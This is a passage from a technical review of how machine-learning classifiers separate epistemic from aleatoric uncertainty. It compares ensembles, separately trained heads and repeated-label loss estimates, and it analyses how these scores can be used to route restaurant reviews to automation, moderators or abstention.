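Bengs and colleagues point out that other methods share this arbitrariness with evidential networks. Most methods for measuring epistemic uncertainty have a setting that directly changes the measured amount, and a more flexible family of models tends to show more of it on the same data.

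### Training separate outputs

Mukherjee and colleagues start from the idea that the two scores should come from different parts of the network. Their classifier first predicts several concepts people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food or the service, and then predicts the overall sentiment from those concepts. This design, called a concept bottleneck, lets the system measure uncertainty about each concept separately.

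The five small predictors from the introduction, called heads, each estimate the probability of every concept from the features of a text encoder that stays fixed during training. They differ in capacity, dropout rate and how they summarise the text, because identical heads would tend to give identical answers. The average of their estimates determines the predicted sentiment, and the variance is the epistemic score. A separate head supplies the aleatoric score.

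Because its heads share an encoder, the five-head system took only 1.2 times the training time and 1.4 times the running time of a single concept model, while a full ensemble took five times as long for each. Its epistemic score also matched the model's errors more closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.287, compared with 0.189 for the full ensemble of concept models. Spearman correlation is 1 when two quantities rank cases in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Making the heads identical reduced the correlation to 0.087, while increasing their number from five to fifteen raised it only to 0.312. Variety among the heads therefore mattered more than their number, though even the highest of these correlations is modest.

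The aleatoric head depends heavily on its training labels. Mukherjee and colleagues compared four ways to obtain the aleatoric score for restaurant reviews:

| Source of the aleatoric score | Correlation with annotator disagreement |
|---|---|
| Head trained on annotator disagreement | 0.785 |
| Noise-likelihood loss, no disagreement labels | 0.523 |
| Entropy-based score, no disagreement labels | 0.412 |
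| Disagreement among the heads, as a proxy | 0.356 |

The noise-likelihood loss works much like Gaussian logits. For each concept, it adds the squared error divided by 2σ² to half the logarithm of σ², where σ is the predicted noise. The sum is smallest when σ equals the size of the error, so the head that predicts σ learns where the model tends to be wrong. Some of those errors come from missing knowledge rather than ambiguity, which may explain much of the fall from 0.785 to 0.523.

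The figure of 0.785 also partly measures missing information. "Disagreement" in this dataset means the share of annotators who marked a concept as "unknown" because they couldn't determine its value from the review. If a review doesn't mention noise levels, all five annotators may choose "unknown", which puts the aleatoric head's target at its maximum even though they agree completely. Missing information is a legitimate source of aleatoric uncertainty, but it calls for a different response from text that readers interpret in conflicting ways. The reviewer could answer a follow-up question about the noise, whereas asking more annotators to read the same text wouldn't help.

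Results on other datasets were weaker. With a head trained on disagreement, the correlation was 0.445 for toxic posts and 0.198 for a dataset with 28 emotions. Without that head, it fell to 0.271 and 0.118. On a new dataset, the labels will probably help, but probably not enough to produce a score as accurate as the one for restaurant reviews.

The companion paper by Mukherjee and colleagues separates the two scores further. It replaces the five heads with one for predictions, one for epistemic uncertainty and one for aleatoric uncertainty. The two uncertainty heads share no trainable parameters, and each receives its own projection of the encoder's features. Training pushes these projections to be orthogonal, so that the heads use different directions in the feature space. The encoder stays fixed because otherwise both heads would reshape it and become linked again.

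The aleatoric head learns to predict the entropy of the annotators' labels. If three of five annotators choose "positive" and two choose "unknown", the target is 0.67. The epistemic head learns to predict the size of the gap between the model's predicted probability for each concept and the recorded label. Training blocks the signal from the epistemic head's loss from reaching the prediction head, so the system can't lower that loss by changing its predictions.

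However, prediction error is a questionable target for epistemic uncertainty because it includes the effects of ambiguity. Suppose 60% of readers would say that a review praises the service, and the model correctly gives a probability of 0.6. The error is 0.4 if the recorded label is "yes" and 0.6 if it is "no", so the expected error is 0.48 even though the model has nothing left to learn. On a clear review, a perfect model would have an error of zero. Giving the heads separate parameters does not remove ambiguity from the epistemic head's target.

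The main results in the companion paper also rely on a penalty that pushes the two scores apart. In a run on restaurant reviews without the penalty, the aleatoric score's correlation with annotator entropy was 0.36 instead of 0.74, and the epistemic score's correlation with errors was 0.02 instead of 0.35. The model's accuracy was also 58.6% instead of 82.3%, so the penalty was probably not the only difference between the runs.

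### Estimating losses from several labels per input

Ahdritz and colleagues use a different method that works with any classifier and doesn't require it to measure its own epistemic uncertainty. The method needs several independent labels for each input, because one label per input isn't enough to tell whether the inputs are ambiguous or the model has failed to distinguish clear cases.

The introduction described a thousand reviews, each with a 60% prediction. Two readers would disagree on 48% of them if every review split readers 60–40, and on none if 600 were plainly positive and 400 plainly negative.

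Higher-order calibration is the formal version of this check. For each set of inputs that it treats alike, a model that meets it predicts a mixture of label distributions that matches the true mixture for that set. The correct mixture is 60% for every review if each one splits readers 60–40, but 100% for 600 reviews and 0% for the other 400 if every review is clear. Ahdritz and colleagues prove, without assumptions about how the data arose, that such a model's aleatoric estimate equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over the set. The guarantee doesn't cover individual inputs, because the model can't distinguish between inputs in the same set.

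Peale and colleagues turn this into a bin-and-estimate procedure that supplies the losses for their routing rule:

1. Collect a calibration set from the cases that the system will receive in use, with several independent labels for each input.
2. Sort the inputs into bins by the model's predicted label and confidence. Peale and colleagues use ten equally filled confidence bins for each predicted label.
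3. For each input in a bin, store the model's prediction and the share of annotators who chose each label.
4. Estimate the bin's irreducible loss as the average loss of a predictor that outputs those shares. Subtract this from the average loss of the model's predictions to get the reducible loss.
5. When a new case arrives, find its bin and apply the rule with the current costs.

Suppose a bin contains five reviews that the model calls positive, each labelled by ten readers. The shares of readers who choose "positive" are 100, 90, 60, 30 and 20%. If a wrong label has a loss of 1, answering "positive" gives expected losses of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, or 0.40 on average. The best answer for each review gives expected losses of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so the irreducible loss is 0.20 and the reducible loss is also 0.20. With a fee of 0.05 for deferring and a penalty of 0.30 for abstaining,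 the expected loss is 0.40 for predicting, 0.25 for deferring and 0.30 for abstaining, so the system should defer new reviews that fall into this bin. A real bin would need far more than five reviews.

Too few labels per input bias the estimate, because a small sample of opinions looks more unanimous than the population it comes from. With one label per review, every review appears to have perfect agreement. The estimated irreducible loss is then zero, all the model's loss appears reducible, and the system may defer cases to moderators even when no moderator can improve the decision.

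A second label reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose readers would split evenly on a review, so that its irreducible loss is 0.50. Two readers will agree half the time, giving an estimate of zero, and disagree half the time, giving 0.50, so the average estimate is 0.25. That average rises to about 0.31 with five labels and 0.38 with ten. The estimate of the model's total loss has no such bias, so underestimating the irreducible loss means overestimating the reducible loss by the same amount.

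Some losses allow an exact correction. With squared error and two possible labels, the irreducible loss on an input is q(1 − q), where q is the true share of one label. An estimate that uses the observed share from k annotators is, on average, (k − 1)/k of the true value, so multiplying it by k/(k − 1) corrects the bias. With two annotators, the estimate is doubled. Ahdritz and colleagues show that two labels per input are enough for squared error, while other measures may need more. Peale and colleagues recommend unbiased estimates when labels are few, although they used the simpler uncorrected version in their experiments.

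The procedure also needs enough inputs in each bin. For a yes-or-no task with two labels per input, a bound by Ahdritz and colleagues implies that roughly 1,000 inputs per bin are enough to estimate the distribution of label pairs to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Twenty bins would then need 20,000 inputs and 40,000 labels. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer may be enough in practice. Wider bins also reduce the number, but the system must then treat more varied cases alike.

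The method doesn't work for tasks where repeated labels are impossible. A second doctor can give an opinion on the same scan, but nobody can observe twice whether the same patient recovers. For such outcomes, the builder must use methods that need only single labels but rely on stronger assumptions. Repeated labels for even a small sample can also help check an ensemble. If the ensemble gives a low aleatoric score to a group of reviews on which annotators often disagree, the score is too low for that group.

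### Choosing a method

Access to the model limits the choice of method as much as the labels do. Many companies can reach their model only through an interface that returns answers, and perhaps probabilities, but not features or parameters. The bin-and-estimate procedure works if the interface returns probabilities, because everything else it needs comes from the builder's own labelled data. A builder who can query several different models can also use an ensemble.

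The companion paper by Mukherjee and colleagues also tests two methods that use only a language model's answers. Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups. P(True) prompts the model to rate its confidence in its answer. Repeated samples from one model can vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the answer. Both methods can help a system decide when to abstain, but each gives a single number, and the four groups require two measurements.

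| Method | One label per input | Several labels per input | Model behind an interface | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with entropy decomposition | Suitable | Suitable; extra labels can check the scores | Only with several models that return probabilities | One run per member |
| Dropout with entropy decomposition | Suitable | Suitable; extra labels can check the scores | No | Often 10 to 50 runs |
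| Gaussian logits with dropout | Suitable, but noise can absorb missing knowledge | Suitable; extra labels can check the scores | No | 30 runs in Mucsányi and colleagues' tests |
| Feature density (DDU) | Suitable | Suitable; extra labels can check the aleatoric score | No | One run |
| Evidential network | Possible, but the epistemic score is disputed | Possible, with the same dispute | No | One run |
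| Separately trained heads | Weak aleatoric score | Suitable | Only if it returns the encoder's features | 1.4 times one run with five heads |
| Bin-and-estimate | Unsuitable | Suitable, with a correction when labels are few | Yes, if it returns probabilities | One run and a table lookup |

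## Testing whether the two measurements are distinct

If two uncertainty scores always rise and fall together, a system that uses both has only one measurement. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi and colleagues found that most pairs of scores come close to this. They reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods and tested them on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes). Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions for each image, which the entropy decomposition can split into an aleatoric and an epistemic score. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them, and de Jong and colleagues give 0.88 as the minimum.

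Correlations this high nearly empty two of the four groups. Suppose a system counts a score as high when it is above the median, and the two scores have a joint bell-shaped distribution. The cases would then divide as follows:

| Rank correlation | Low-low | High-epistemic | High-aleatoric | High-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 24% | 24% | 26% |
| 0.78 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
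| 0.93 | 44% | 6% | 6% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 48% | 2% | 2% | 48% |

When the correlation between the two measurements is 0.99, almost no cases fall into the two middle groups, for which Mukherjee and colleagues propose data collection and human review. A single confidence threshold would sort the cases about as well.

The companion paper by Mukherjee and colleagues shows a similar pattern in 500 predictions on MAQA*, a set of factual questions with several valid answers. When both scores came from semantic entropy, their correlation was 0.85 and only 105 predictions fell into the two middle groups, where the scores disagree. With separately trained outputs, 263 did. The semantic entropy scores still carried some information where they disagreed, since accuracy was 61% in the high-epistemic group and 79% in the high-aleatoric group.

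### Why accurate scores can correlate

De Jong and colleagues argue that a high correlation doesn't prove that a method has failed. Mucsányi and colleagues had found that ambiguous images are underrepresented in ImageNet, so a model learns less about them and the two true uncertainties tend to be high together. Accurate scores would then have to correlate too. The proof of this treats each score as a positive multiple of the true quantity plus noise. The covariance of the scores is then the covariance of the true quantities times the two multiples, so it is positive whenever the true quantities have positive covariance.

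Two scores can also correlate because they measure the same thing. If a system reports total uncertainty under two names, the correlation between its scores is 1. The system can still pass a test that only checks whether each score rises with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure, because total uncertainty rises with both kinds. De Jong and colleagues therefore also require orthogonality, meaning that neither score follows the other kind of uncertainty when the true amounts of the two kinds are unrelated.

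This argument explains why the scores correlate, but probably not why they correlate so strongly. Independent noise in the two scores can only make their correlation weaker than that of the true quantities. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet is at most 0.45. Because true epistemic uncertainty can't be observed, they compared human disagreement with the models' own epistemic scores, and errors in those scores may hide part of the relationship. Even so, the gap between 0.45 and 0.78 is large.

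They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary classifier and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting corrupted images and had no correlation with human disagreement. But the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

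### Changing one uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues get around the missing true values by changing one uncertainty while holding the other roughly constant. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model on 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the training data, with the same class proportions each time. As the training set shrinks, only the epistemic score should rise.
2. Train it on the full set with between 0 and 100% of the labels randomly shuffled, in steps of 10 percentage points. As the share of shuffled labels grows, only the aleatoric score should rise.
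3. In each series, calculate the correlation between each average score and the model's error rate. The ideal is 1 for the score that should rise and 0 for the one that should stay level.
4. Average the four distances from these ideals. De Jong and colleagues call the result the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error, and a perfect pair has an error of zero.

The smaller training sets need proportionally more passes through the data. Otherwise the model doesn't finish learning from them, and the missing knowledge appears as aleatoric uncertainty.

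The table shows results for ensembles with the entropy decomposition. The paper gives the two ImageNet figures for leakage without their signs.

| Ensemble | Less data: epistemic (ideal 1) | Less data: aleatoric (ideal 0) | Shuffled labels: aleatoric (ideal 1) | Shuffled labels: epistemic (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 0.96 | −0.90 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned from ImageNet | 0.73 | above 0.9 | 0.98 | above 0.9 |
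| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Each score generally responds to its own kind of uncertainty, but most also respond to the other kind. The ImageNet ensemble came closest to passing. Its epistemic score responded to missing data and hardly at all to shuffled labels, but its aleatoric score responded to both.

The −0.90 for CIFAR-10 means that the aleatoric score fell as the training set shrank, although the images were no less ambiguous. One likely reason is that the entropy decomposition divides a total with a fixed maximum, so a large epistemic part limits how large the aleatoric part can be. A router could therefore treat ambiguous reviews of an unfamiliar kind as clear ones that the model hasn't learned, and send them to a paid moderator who can't settle them.

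Gaussian logits did worse. When the researchers shuffled labels in CIFAR-10, the epistemic score from a Gaussian-logits ensemble had a 0.996 correlation with the error rate, so label noise alone raised the score meant to measure missing knowledge.

The fine-tuned ensemble matters most to many builders, since they usually start from a pretrained model. Its epistemic scores were very small, and its two uncertainty scores were almost impossible to tell apart. All three members started from the same pretrained weights, so their predictions probably differed little. De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining may also explain some of the earlier ImageNet results, because Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks in those experiments.

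These tests have limits. A correlation shows how consistently a score moves, not how far, so a score that drifts by a tiny amount in every run can look like a serious leak. The ImageNet result also comes from one run with four settings in each series, too few to establish that a correlation is zero. Finally, the tests use averages over a whole dataset, so a score could pass while being wrong on many of the individual cases a router has to sort.

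In another experiment, De Jong and colleagues left one class out of training and checked whether each score could pick out images of it. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image from the missing class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image from a known class. An aleatoric score should have an AUROC near 0.5, which is chance, because the model could not have learned how ambiguous the new class is. For ensembles with the entropy decomposition, the average AUROC was 0.743 for the aleatoric score and 0.741 for the epistemic one.

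### What separate outputs achieve

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the high correlations to deriving both scores from the same prediction. They cite an impossibility result by Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) in *The illusion of certainty*. As they explain it, different combinations of ambiguity and missing knowledge can lead to the same best prediction, so no formula that uses only the prediction can distinguish them.

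For the waiter sentence, for example, a formula that receives only the model's 60% must return the same two scores whether readers would split 60–40 or all agree, so it is wrong in at least one case.

This form of the result doesn't rule out a correct split for ensembles, because an ensemble provides more than one prediction. The evidence against ensembles comes mainly from experiments.

The theorem doesn't apply to separately trained outputs because the system doesn't calculate either score from its predicted probabilities. The aleatoric output also learns from annotator disagreement, which supplies information that the prediction lacks. The correlation between the two scores was at most 0.08 on each of the five datasets. On restaurant reviews, it was 0.05, compared with 0.79 for an ensemble.

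That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Training directly penalizes this correlation, and the researchers chose when to stop training by checking how low it was on validation data, so we would expect it to fall. Without the penalty, the correlation on restaurant reviews was between 0.12 and 0.23, still far below the ensemble's.

Low correlation also doesn't show that either score measures what it should, since the outputs of two random number generators would have a correlation near zero. In the restaurant-review runs without the penalty, the correlation between the epistemic score and the model's errors did not exceed 0.03 under any of the settings tried. On the dataset with 28 emotions, the correlation between the aleatoric score and annotator disagreement was zero.

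In one comparison, the aleatoric score tracked ambiguity better when the two scores were more correlated. Mukherjee and colleagues removed both the penalty and the constraint that makes the outputs use different features, then trained the system on MAQA*. The correlation between the scores rose from 0.07 to 0.85, but the aleatoric score's correlation with the questions' measured ambiguity also rose, from 0.45 to 0.91, while the system's accuracy barely changed. This supports their claim that the constraint and the penalty keep the scores distinct, but it also suggests that reducing the correlation between scores can make one of them less accurate.

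A more useful result is that separate outputs detected errors better than an ensemble when questions were ambiguous. On the least ambiguous MAQA* questions, the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.76 for separate outputs and 0.73 for the ensemble. On the most ambiguous, it was 0.65 for separate outputs and 0.53, close to guessing, for the ensemble.

### Conflicting definitions

Researchers also disagree about what the scores should measure. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a learner that must estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. After training, the learner has ruled out every possibility except that the answer is always yes or that it is always no.

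One definition equates epistemic uncertainty with disagreement among the remaining models. The two models left in this example disagree completely, so the uncertainty is at its maximum. Another definition depends on how many models remain plausible, and since only two do, the uncertainty is close to zero. A third uses the density of training data near the input, and its value is not fixed in this example.

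The table compares this learner with one that has learned nothing and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible.

| Definition of epistemic uncertainty | Only "always yes" and "always no" remain | Every probability is equally plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, from the entropy decomposition | 0.69 (maximum) | 0.19 |
| Number of plausible models | Near zero | Maximum |

The disagreement measure assigns more uncertainty to the learner that has ruled out almost everything than to the one that has ruled out nothing. This is the right order for deciding whether to defer a case now. A single observation would remove the first learner's uncertainty, but until it arrives, half of that learner's guesses will be wrong, and a better-informed decider would get them all right. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the first learner's reducible loss is 0.50. The second learner's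 is 0.25 on average, because some of its errors would remain even if it knew the true probability.

Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count the errors of an overly simple model as epistemic, but other researchers call them aleatoric because no model of the chosen type can avoid them. The test that shrinks the training set can miss these errors because more data does little to reduce them.

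*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that some epistemic uncertainty doesn't shrink with more data of the same kind, and that an ensemble's disagreement may reveal little about it. When the training objective fully determines what each network should predict, the ensemble's members converge on the same answer and their disagreement falls to zero, even though epistemic uncertainty remains. In an experiment, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed constant.

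In the other regime, networks fit a fixed training set exactly, which is closer to how builders usually train ensembles. Young proves that the variance between members is then proportional to the square of the scale of their random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the variance without changing what the model can learn from the data. The variance also depends on the input, so it may still help rank cases, but builders can't use its size to judge whether a case is worth a moderator's fee. De Jong and colleagues saw a related effect with dropout, where the share of the network switched off during training substantially changed how well the scores separated.

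### Whether separation lowers costs

Peale and colleagues tested routing decisions directly by comparing two routers that sent cases to a stronger decider, one in order of estimated reducible loss and the other in order of total uncertainty. They compared the overall loss each router left at each share of cases sent. The stronger decider was the oracle from their theory, so the experiments don't show how much a real expert would help.

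| Dataset | Task | Labels per input | Gain over total uncertainty after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Yes-or-no labels with known probabilities | 100 | Large for one pattern, almost none for another |
| CIFAR-10H | Small images in ten classes | At least 47 | Little |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 5 | Little |
| ChaosNLI | The same task as SNLI | 100 | Little |

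Ambiguity varied widely between inputs in both synthetic patterns in the table. In the pattern with almost no gain, the model tended to predict about 50% in the regions where its reducible loss was highest. Total uncertainty was also highest there, so ranking by it put the cases in nearly the right order. Variation in ambiguity is therefore not enough to make separation worthwhile; reducible loss must also rank the cases differently from total uncertainty.

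On the real datasets, Peale and colleagues' router did much better than total uncertainty with the models as trained, but most of the advantage disappeared once they calibrated the models. That part had come from correcting unreliable probabilities, which a builder can do with one label per input and without separating the types of uncertainty.

Peale and colleagues suspect that the training process or their choice of bins, rather than the datasets, made the two losses rise and fall together. Bins based on the model's prediction and confidence can mix clear and ambiguous inputs. In another synthetic test, the best possible router did better with ten bins based on the input than with thirty based on the model's predictions. For photographs, they suggest adding a feature such as blurriness.

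They also trained a separate model to predict reducible loss from the input and the prediction. It performed well and beat the binning method on some datasets. Unlike the binning method, however, it got worse when they changed the loss function without retraining.

The last experiment let the router predict, defer or abstain. On SNLI, with a penalty of 0.05 for deferring and penalties from 0.1 to 0.8 for abstaining, it had a lower loss than routers that could only predict or defer, or only predict or abstain. On the other datasets, it did better or about as well. These results support offering all three actions, but they don't show that choosing among them requires two uncertainty measures, because Peale and colleagues didn't test a three-action router based on total uncertainty alone.

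### A test to run before adopting two measures

A builder can combine these experiments into one test that uses the intended system's model, training method and costs. The test requires a held-out set of typical cases, each with several independent labels.

1. Calibrate the model, so that the comparison doesn't give two measures credit for fixing poor probabilities.
2. Sort the held-out cases into the four groups and count them. If the high-epistemic and high-aleatoric groups are almost empty, the second score can change few decisions.
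3. Retrain on 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the data, and on the full set with 0, 25, 50 and 75% of the labels shuffled. The full set with no shuffling belongs to both series, so this takes seven training runs, or 35 networks for an ensemble of five. Plot both scores to see how far they move as well as in which direction. Check that accuracy changes clearly in each series, and repeat the runs several times if the dataset is small.
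4. Use the repeated labels to estimate irreducible and reducible loss in each of the four groups, correcting for bias if there are only a few labels per case. The high-epistemic group should have more reducible loss than the high-aleatoric group, and less irreducible loss.
5. Set the thresholds on one part of the held-out cases. On the rest, compare the total cost of routing with two scores and routing with calibrated total uncertainty, allowing both systems the same actions.

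On CIFAR-10, De Jong and colleagues found that using four settings per series gave an error score within about 0.05 of the score from using ten. Pretrained models need to be fine-tuned the same way in the test as in use, because results from models trained from scratch may not apply to them.

The fifth step should decide the matter, because well-separated scores are neither necessary nor sufficient for saving money. In the earlier example, a moderator's fee is 0.05 and the penalty for leaving a review untagged is 0.30. Suppose half the doubtful reviews are high-epistemic and half are high-aleatoric. A router that uses only total uncertainty can't distinguish them, so it does best by sending them all to a moderator, at an average cost of 0.265. A router that sorts them perfectly sends only the high-epistemic ones and leaves the others untagged, which lowers the average to 0.19.

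If the scores sort 80% of each group correctly, the average cost is 0.227, and about half of the saving is gone. At 60%, the cost is 0.264, and almost no saving is left to justify the extra labels and training. The saving also depends on the mix of cases. If only one doubtful review in ten were high-epistemic, the simpler router would leave every doubtful review untagged at a cost of 0.30 each, and even perfect sorting would save only 0.022 per review.

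## Setting thresholds and sorting the cases

Uncertainty scores are continuous, so someone has to choose the thresholds between "low" and "high" before a system can sort cases into four groups. In the restaurant-review experiment behind the four-way scheme, Mukherjee and colleagues set both thresholds at the median. A builder could instead base them on costs or on the number of cases that staff can handle.

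### Medians, quotas and costs

Setting each threshold at the median of a set of scored cases requires no labels or cost estimates, but half the cases will count as high on each score however good the model is. A model that got 999 of 1,000 reviews right would still have 500 with "high" epistemic uncertainty. If retraining halved every epistemic score and the builder recomputed the median, the same reviews would be above it, so the share marked as lacking knowledge would stay at half.

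Median thresholds also make the group sizes depend only on how often the two scores agree, not on how many cases are hard. If the scores are unrelated, a site with 10,000 reviews a day would send a quarter of them, 2,500, to its moderators, even if it had only two.

The threshold can also separate cases that hardly differ. "Been there many times." scored 0.005 and counted as high-epistemic, while "It was what it was." scored 0.003 and counted as low. The scores are variances among the five heads' probabilities, so these correspond to typical spreads of about 7 and 5 percentage points. "Food was superb but the service was atrocious." scored 0.056, a spread of about 24 points, and fell in the high half with the first review.

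A quota is based on how many cases people can review. If moderators can read 500 reviews a day, the site sends them the 500 with the highest scores. *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026) describes a test on synthetic data in which the model had to answer at least 90% of cases. Abstaining on the rest raised accuracy on the cases it answered from 95.10% to 98.17%. If the model answered exactly 90%, it would have made about 17 errors in 900 answers instead of 49 in 1,000, so it would have been wrong on about a third of the cases it withheld.

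A quota keeps the workload steady, but how uncertain a case must be to reach a moderator varies from day to day. If the quota is 500 and a new kind of restaurant brings in many unfamiliar reviews, the 501st case may need a moderator as much as the first but won't get one. On a quiet day, moderators will read reviews that the model classified correctly.

Which cases the site defers matters as much as how many. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) points out that deferring helps only where the expert does better than the model, and ambiguity alone doesn't guarantee that. The site should therefore rank cases by how much deferring saves over the cheapest alternative. In the earlier cost example, with a penalty of 0.50 for a missing tag, deferring saves 0.35 on a high-epistemic review and 0.05 on a high-high one, so moderators should take the high-epistemic reviews first.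 If their time runs out at a case that would have saved 0.20, the quota has the same effect as raising the moderator's fee from 0.05 to 0.25.

The cost rule sets each threshold without reference to other cases. With a fee of 0.05, any reducible loss above 0.05 counts as high, whether that describes 2% of reviews or 60%. The same approach works when the model predicts a quantity. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers a choice between predicting, with squared error as the loss, and abstaining at a fixed cost. When a model predicts the mean, its expected squared error is the variance, so the threshold on the variance equals the cost of abstaining.

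Most uncertainty scores for classifiers aren't in units of loss, but a builder can convert them using held-out cases that have several labels each. The builder sorts the cases by epistemic score, estimates the average reducible loss in each tenth, and sets the threshold where that average rises above the fee. If the average doesn't rise with the score, no threshold on that score will work.

*JUCAL* suggests comparing the two uncertainties with each other across a whole dataset, which avoids setting a threshold for each. But for a single case, the comparison would show only which uncertainty is larger, so it couldn't distinguish a review where both are low from one where both are high.

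Thresholds will change as costs and staffing change. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, recommends keeping thresholds outside the model as a recorded policy. For each decision, the system logs the model version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final route, so an auditor can reconstruct why a case went where it did. Chandrasekaran leaves the user to set the costs and choose thresholds that fit them. Some other methods provide a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate, which is most useful for the cases a system automates.

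### Accuracy on restaurant reviews

The restaurant reviews come from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a public dataset that began with 2,299 OpenTable reviews. Crowdworkers then rewrote these to change what they conveyed about the food, service, ambiance or noise, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers judged each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated each whole text from one to five stars.

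Mukherjee and colleagues trained their classifier to predict the overall sentiment, and found these accuracies in the four groups:

| Group | Proposed response | Accuracy | Errors per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-low | Automate | 78.8% | 21 |
| High-epistemic | Collect training data | 56.6% | 43 |
| High-aleatoric | Human review | 85.7% | 14 |
| High-high | Abstain or escalate | 65.3% | 35 |

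These figures are plain accuracies, although Mukherjee and colleagues label them "ΔAccuracy", a term they also use for the gain from correcting a prediction. They give the error rate of the low-low group as 21.2%, which is 100 minus 78.8, and the four figures average 71.6%, the overall accuracy of one version of their system.

The epistemic score worked as intended. The model was about 20 percentage points less accurate when epistemic uncertainty was high, whether aleatoric uncertainty was low or high. The aleatoric score had the opposite relationship to accuracy. At both levels of epistemic uncertainty, the model was more accurate on the reviews with *high* aleatoric uncertainty.

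As a result, the group the scheme calls safe to automate has a higher error rate, about one in five reviews, than the group it sends to people. The second threshold makes automation worse. If the low-low and high-aleatoric groups are the same size, a site that ignored the aleatoric score and automated every review with low epistemic uncertainty would automate twice as many reviews and lower its selective risk from 21.2% to about 17.8%. A builder can run the same comparison on any held-out set before adding a second threshold.

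Mukherjee and colleagues call the high accuracy of the high-aleatoric group an apparent paradox. They argue that the aleatoric score measures disagreement among annotators, not how difficult a review is to classify. Many reviews in the group have a clear majority label, which the model predicts correctly, but a minority of annotators disagree, which raises the score. They conclude that a person should still look at these reviews because some users may legitimately reject the majority's label.

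The clear majorities result partly from how Abraham and colleagues divided the dataset. On about 12% of the texts, no star rating received three of the five votes. The team put all of these texts in the training set, along with every other version of the same reviews, to avoid doubt about how to score a model. Unless Mukherjee and colleagues made their own split, their test set had none of the most contested reviews, so the 85.7% doesn't measure the model's accuracy on those.

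The dissenting minority is harder to find. The aleatoric head learned from the "unknown" labels for the four aspects rather than from disagreement about a review's overall sentiment, so the explanation depends on what those labels record.

### What "unknown" means

According to Abraham and colleagues, "unknown" means that the review does not express the aspect's value. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), which uses the same dataset, lists the label as "n/a". Workers saw the option as "Can't tell", which could also cover a review that mentions the noise but leaves its quality unclear. If such reviews were common, we would expect the workers to split often, but by Abraham and colleagues' counts, only 1.4% of the aspect judgements lacked a majority.

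Many "unknown" labels may not be judgements at all. In the sample record that Abraham and colleagues publish with the dataset, a complaint about an overbooked restaurant has five labels for service, five for noise and none for food or ambiance. The rates that Mukherjee and colleagues report are too high for the labelled aspects alone, but match closely if blanks count as "unknown" too:

| Aspect | "Unknown" among labelled texts | "Unknown" or blank among all texts | Rate in Mukherjee and colleagues |
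|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 19% | 24% | 25% |
| Service | 32% | 45% | 45% |
| Ambiance | 47% | 62% | 63% |
| Noise | 62% | 76% | 76% |

If they prepared the data that way, about 44% of the "unknown" cases are blanks, for which no annotator expressed doubt.

The aleatoric score therefore seems to measure mainly what a review leaves out. Consistent with this, reviews in the two high-aleatoric groups averaged 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 in the other two. "Disappointing." mentions none of the four aspects, so its aleatoric score is 0.89, yet its overall sentiment is clear. A longer review can praise the lobster and criticize the service, which lowers its aleatoric score but makes it harder to classify. This probably explains the accuracies better than a dissenting minority does. The score is not a simple count of missing aspects, however, since "Best restaurant in the city!" also mentions none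 of them and scored only 0.08.

Some "unknown" labels do reflect different readings. For "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", three workers answered "unknown" for ambiance, one positive and one negative. The overall sentiment was still clear, since three workers gave the review five stars and two gave it four. Disagreement and "unknown" labels also overlap statistically. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the aleatoric head on the entropy of the votes, the score's correlation with the "unknown" rate fell only from 0.785 to 0.756.

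Still, the two targets can be opposites for a single aspect. When all the workers answer "unknown", the target is at its maximum in the restaurant-review paper but 0 in the companion paper by Mukherjee and colleagues, which uses vote entropy. When three workers answer positive and two negative, a real disagreement, the target is 0 in the restaurant-review paper and 0.67 in the companion paper. A builder who reuses either method should check how it treats unanimous "unknown" labels and blanks before training.

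A moderator who reads the review "Disappointing." can't supply the information it leaves out, and if the site needs only the overall sentiment, the model's answer is probably good enough. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about reviews that readers interpret in conflicting ways, which are the ones the argument for human judgement concerns.

### Correcting individual concepts

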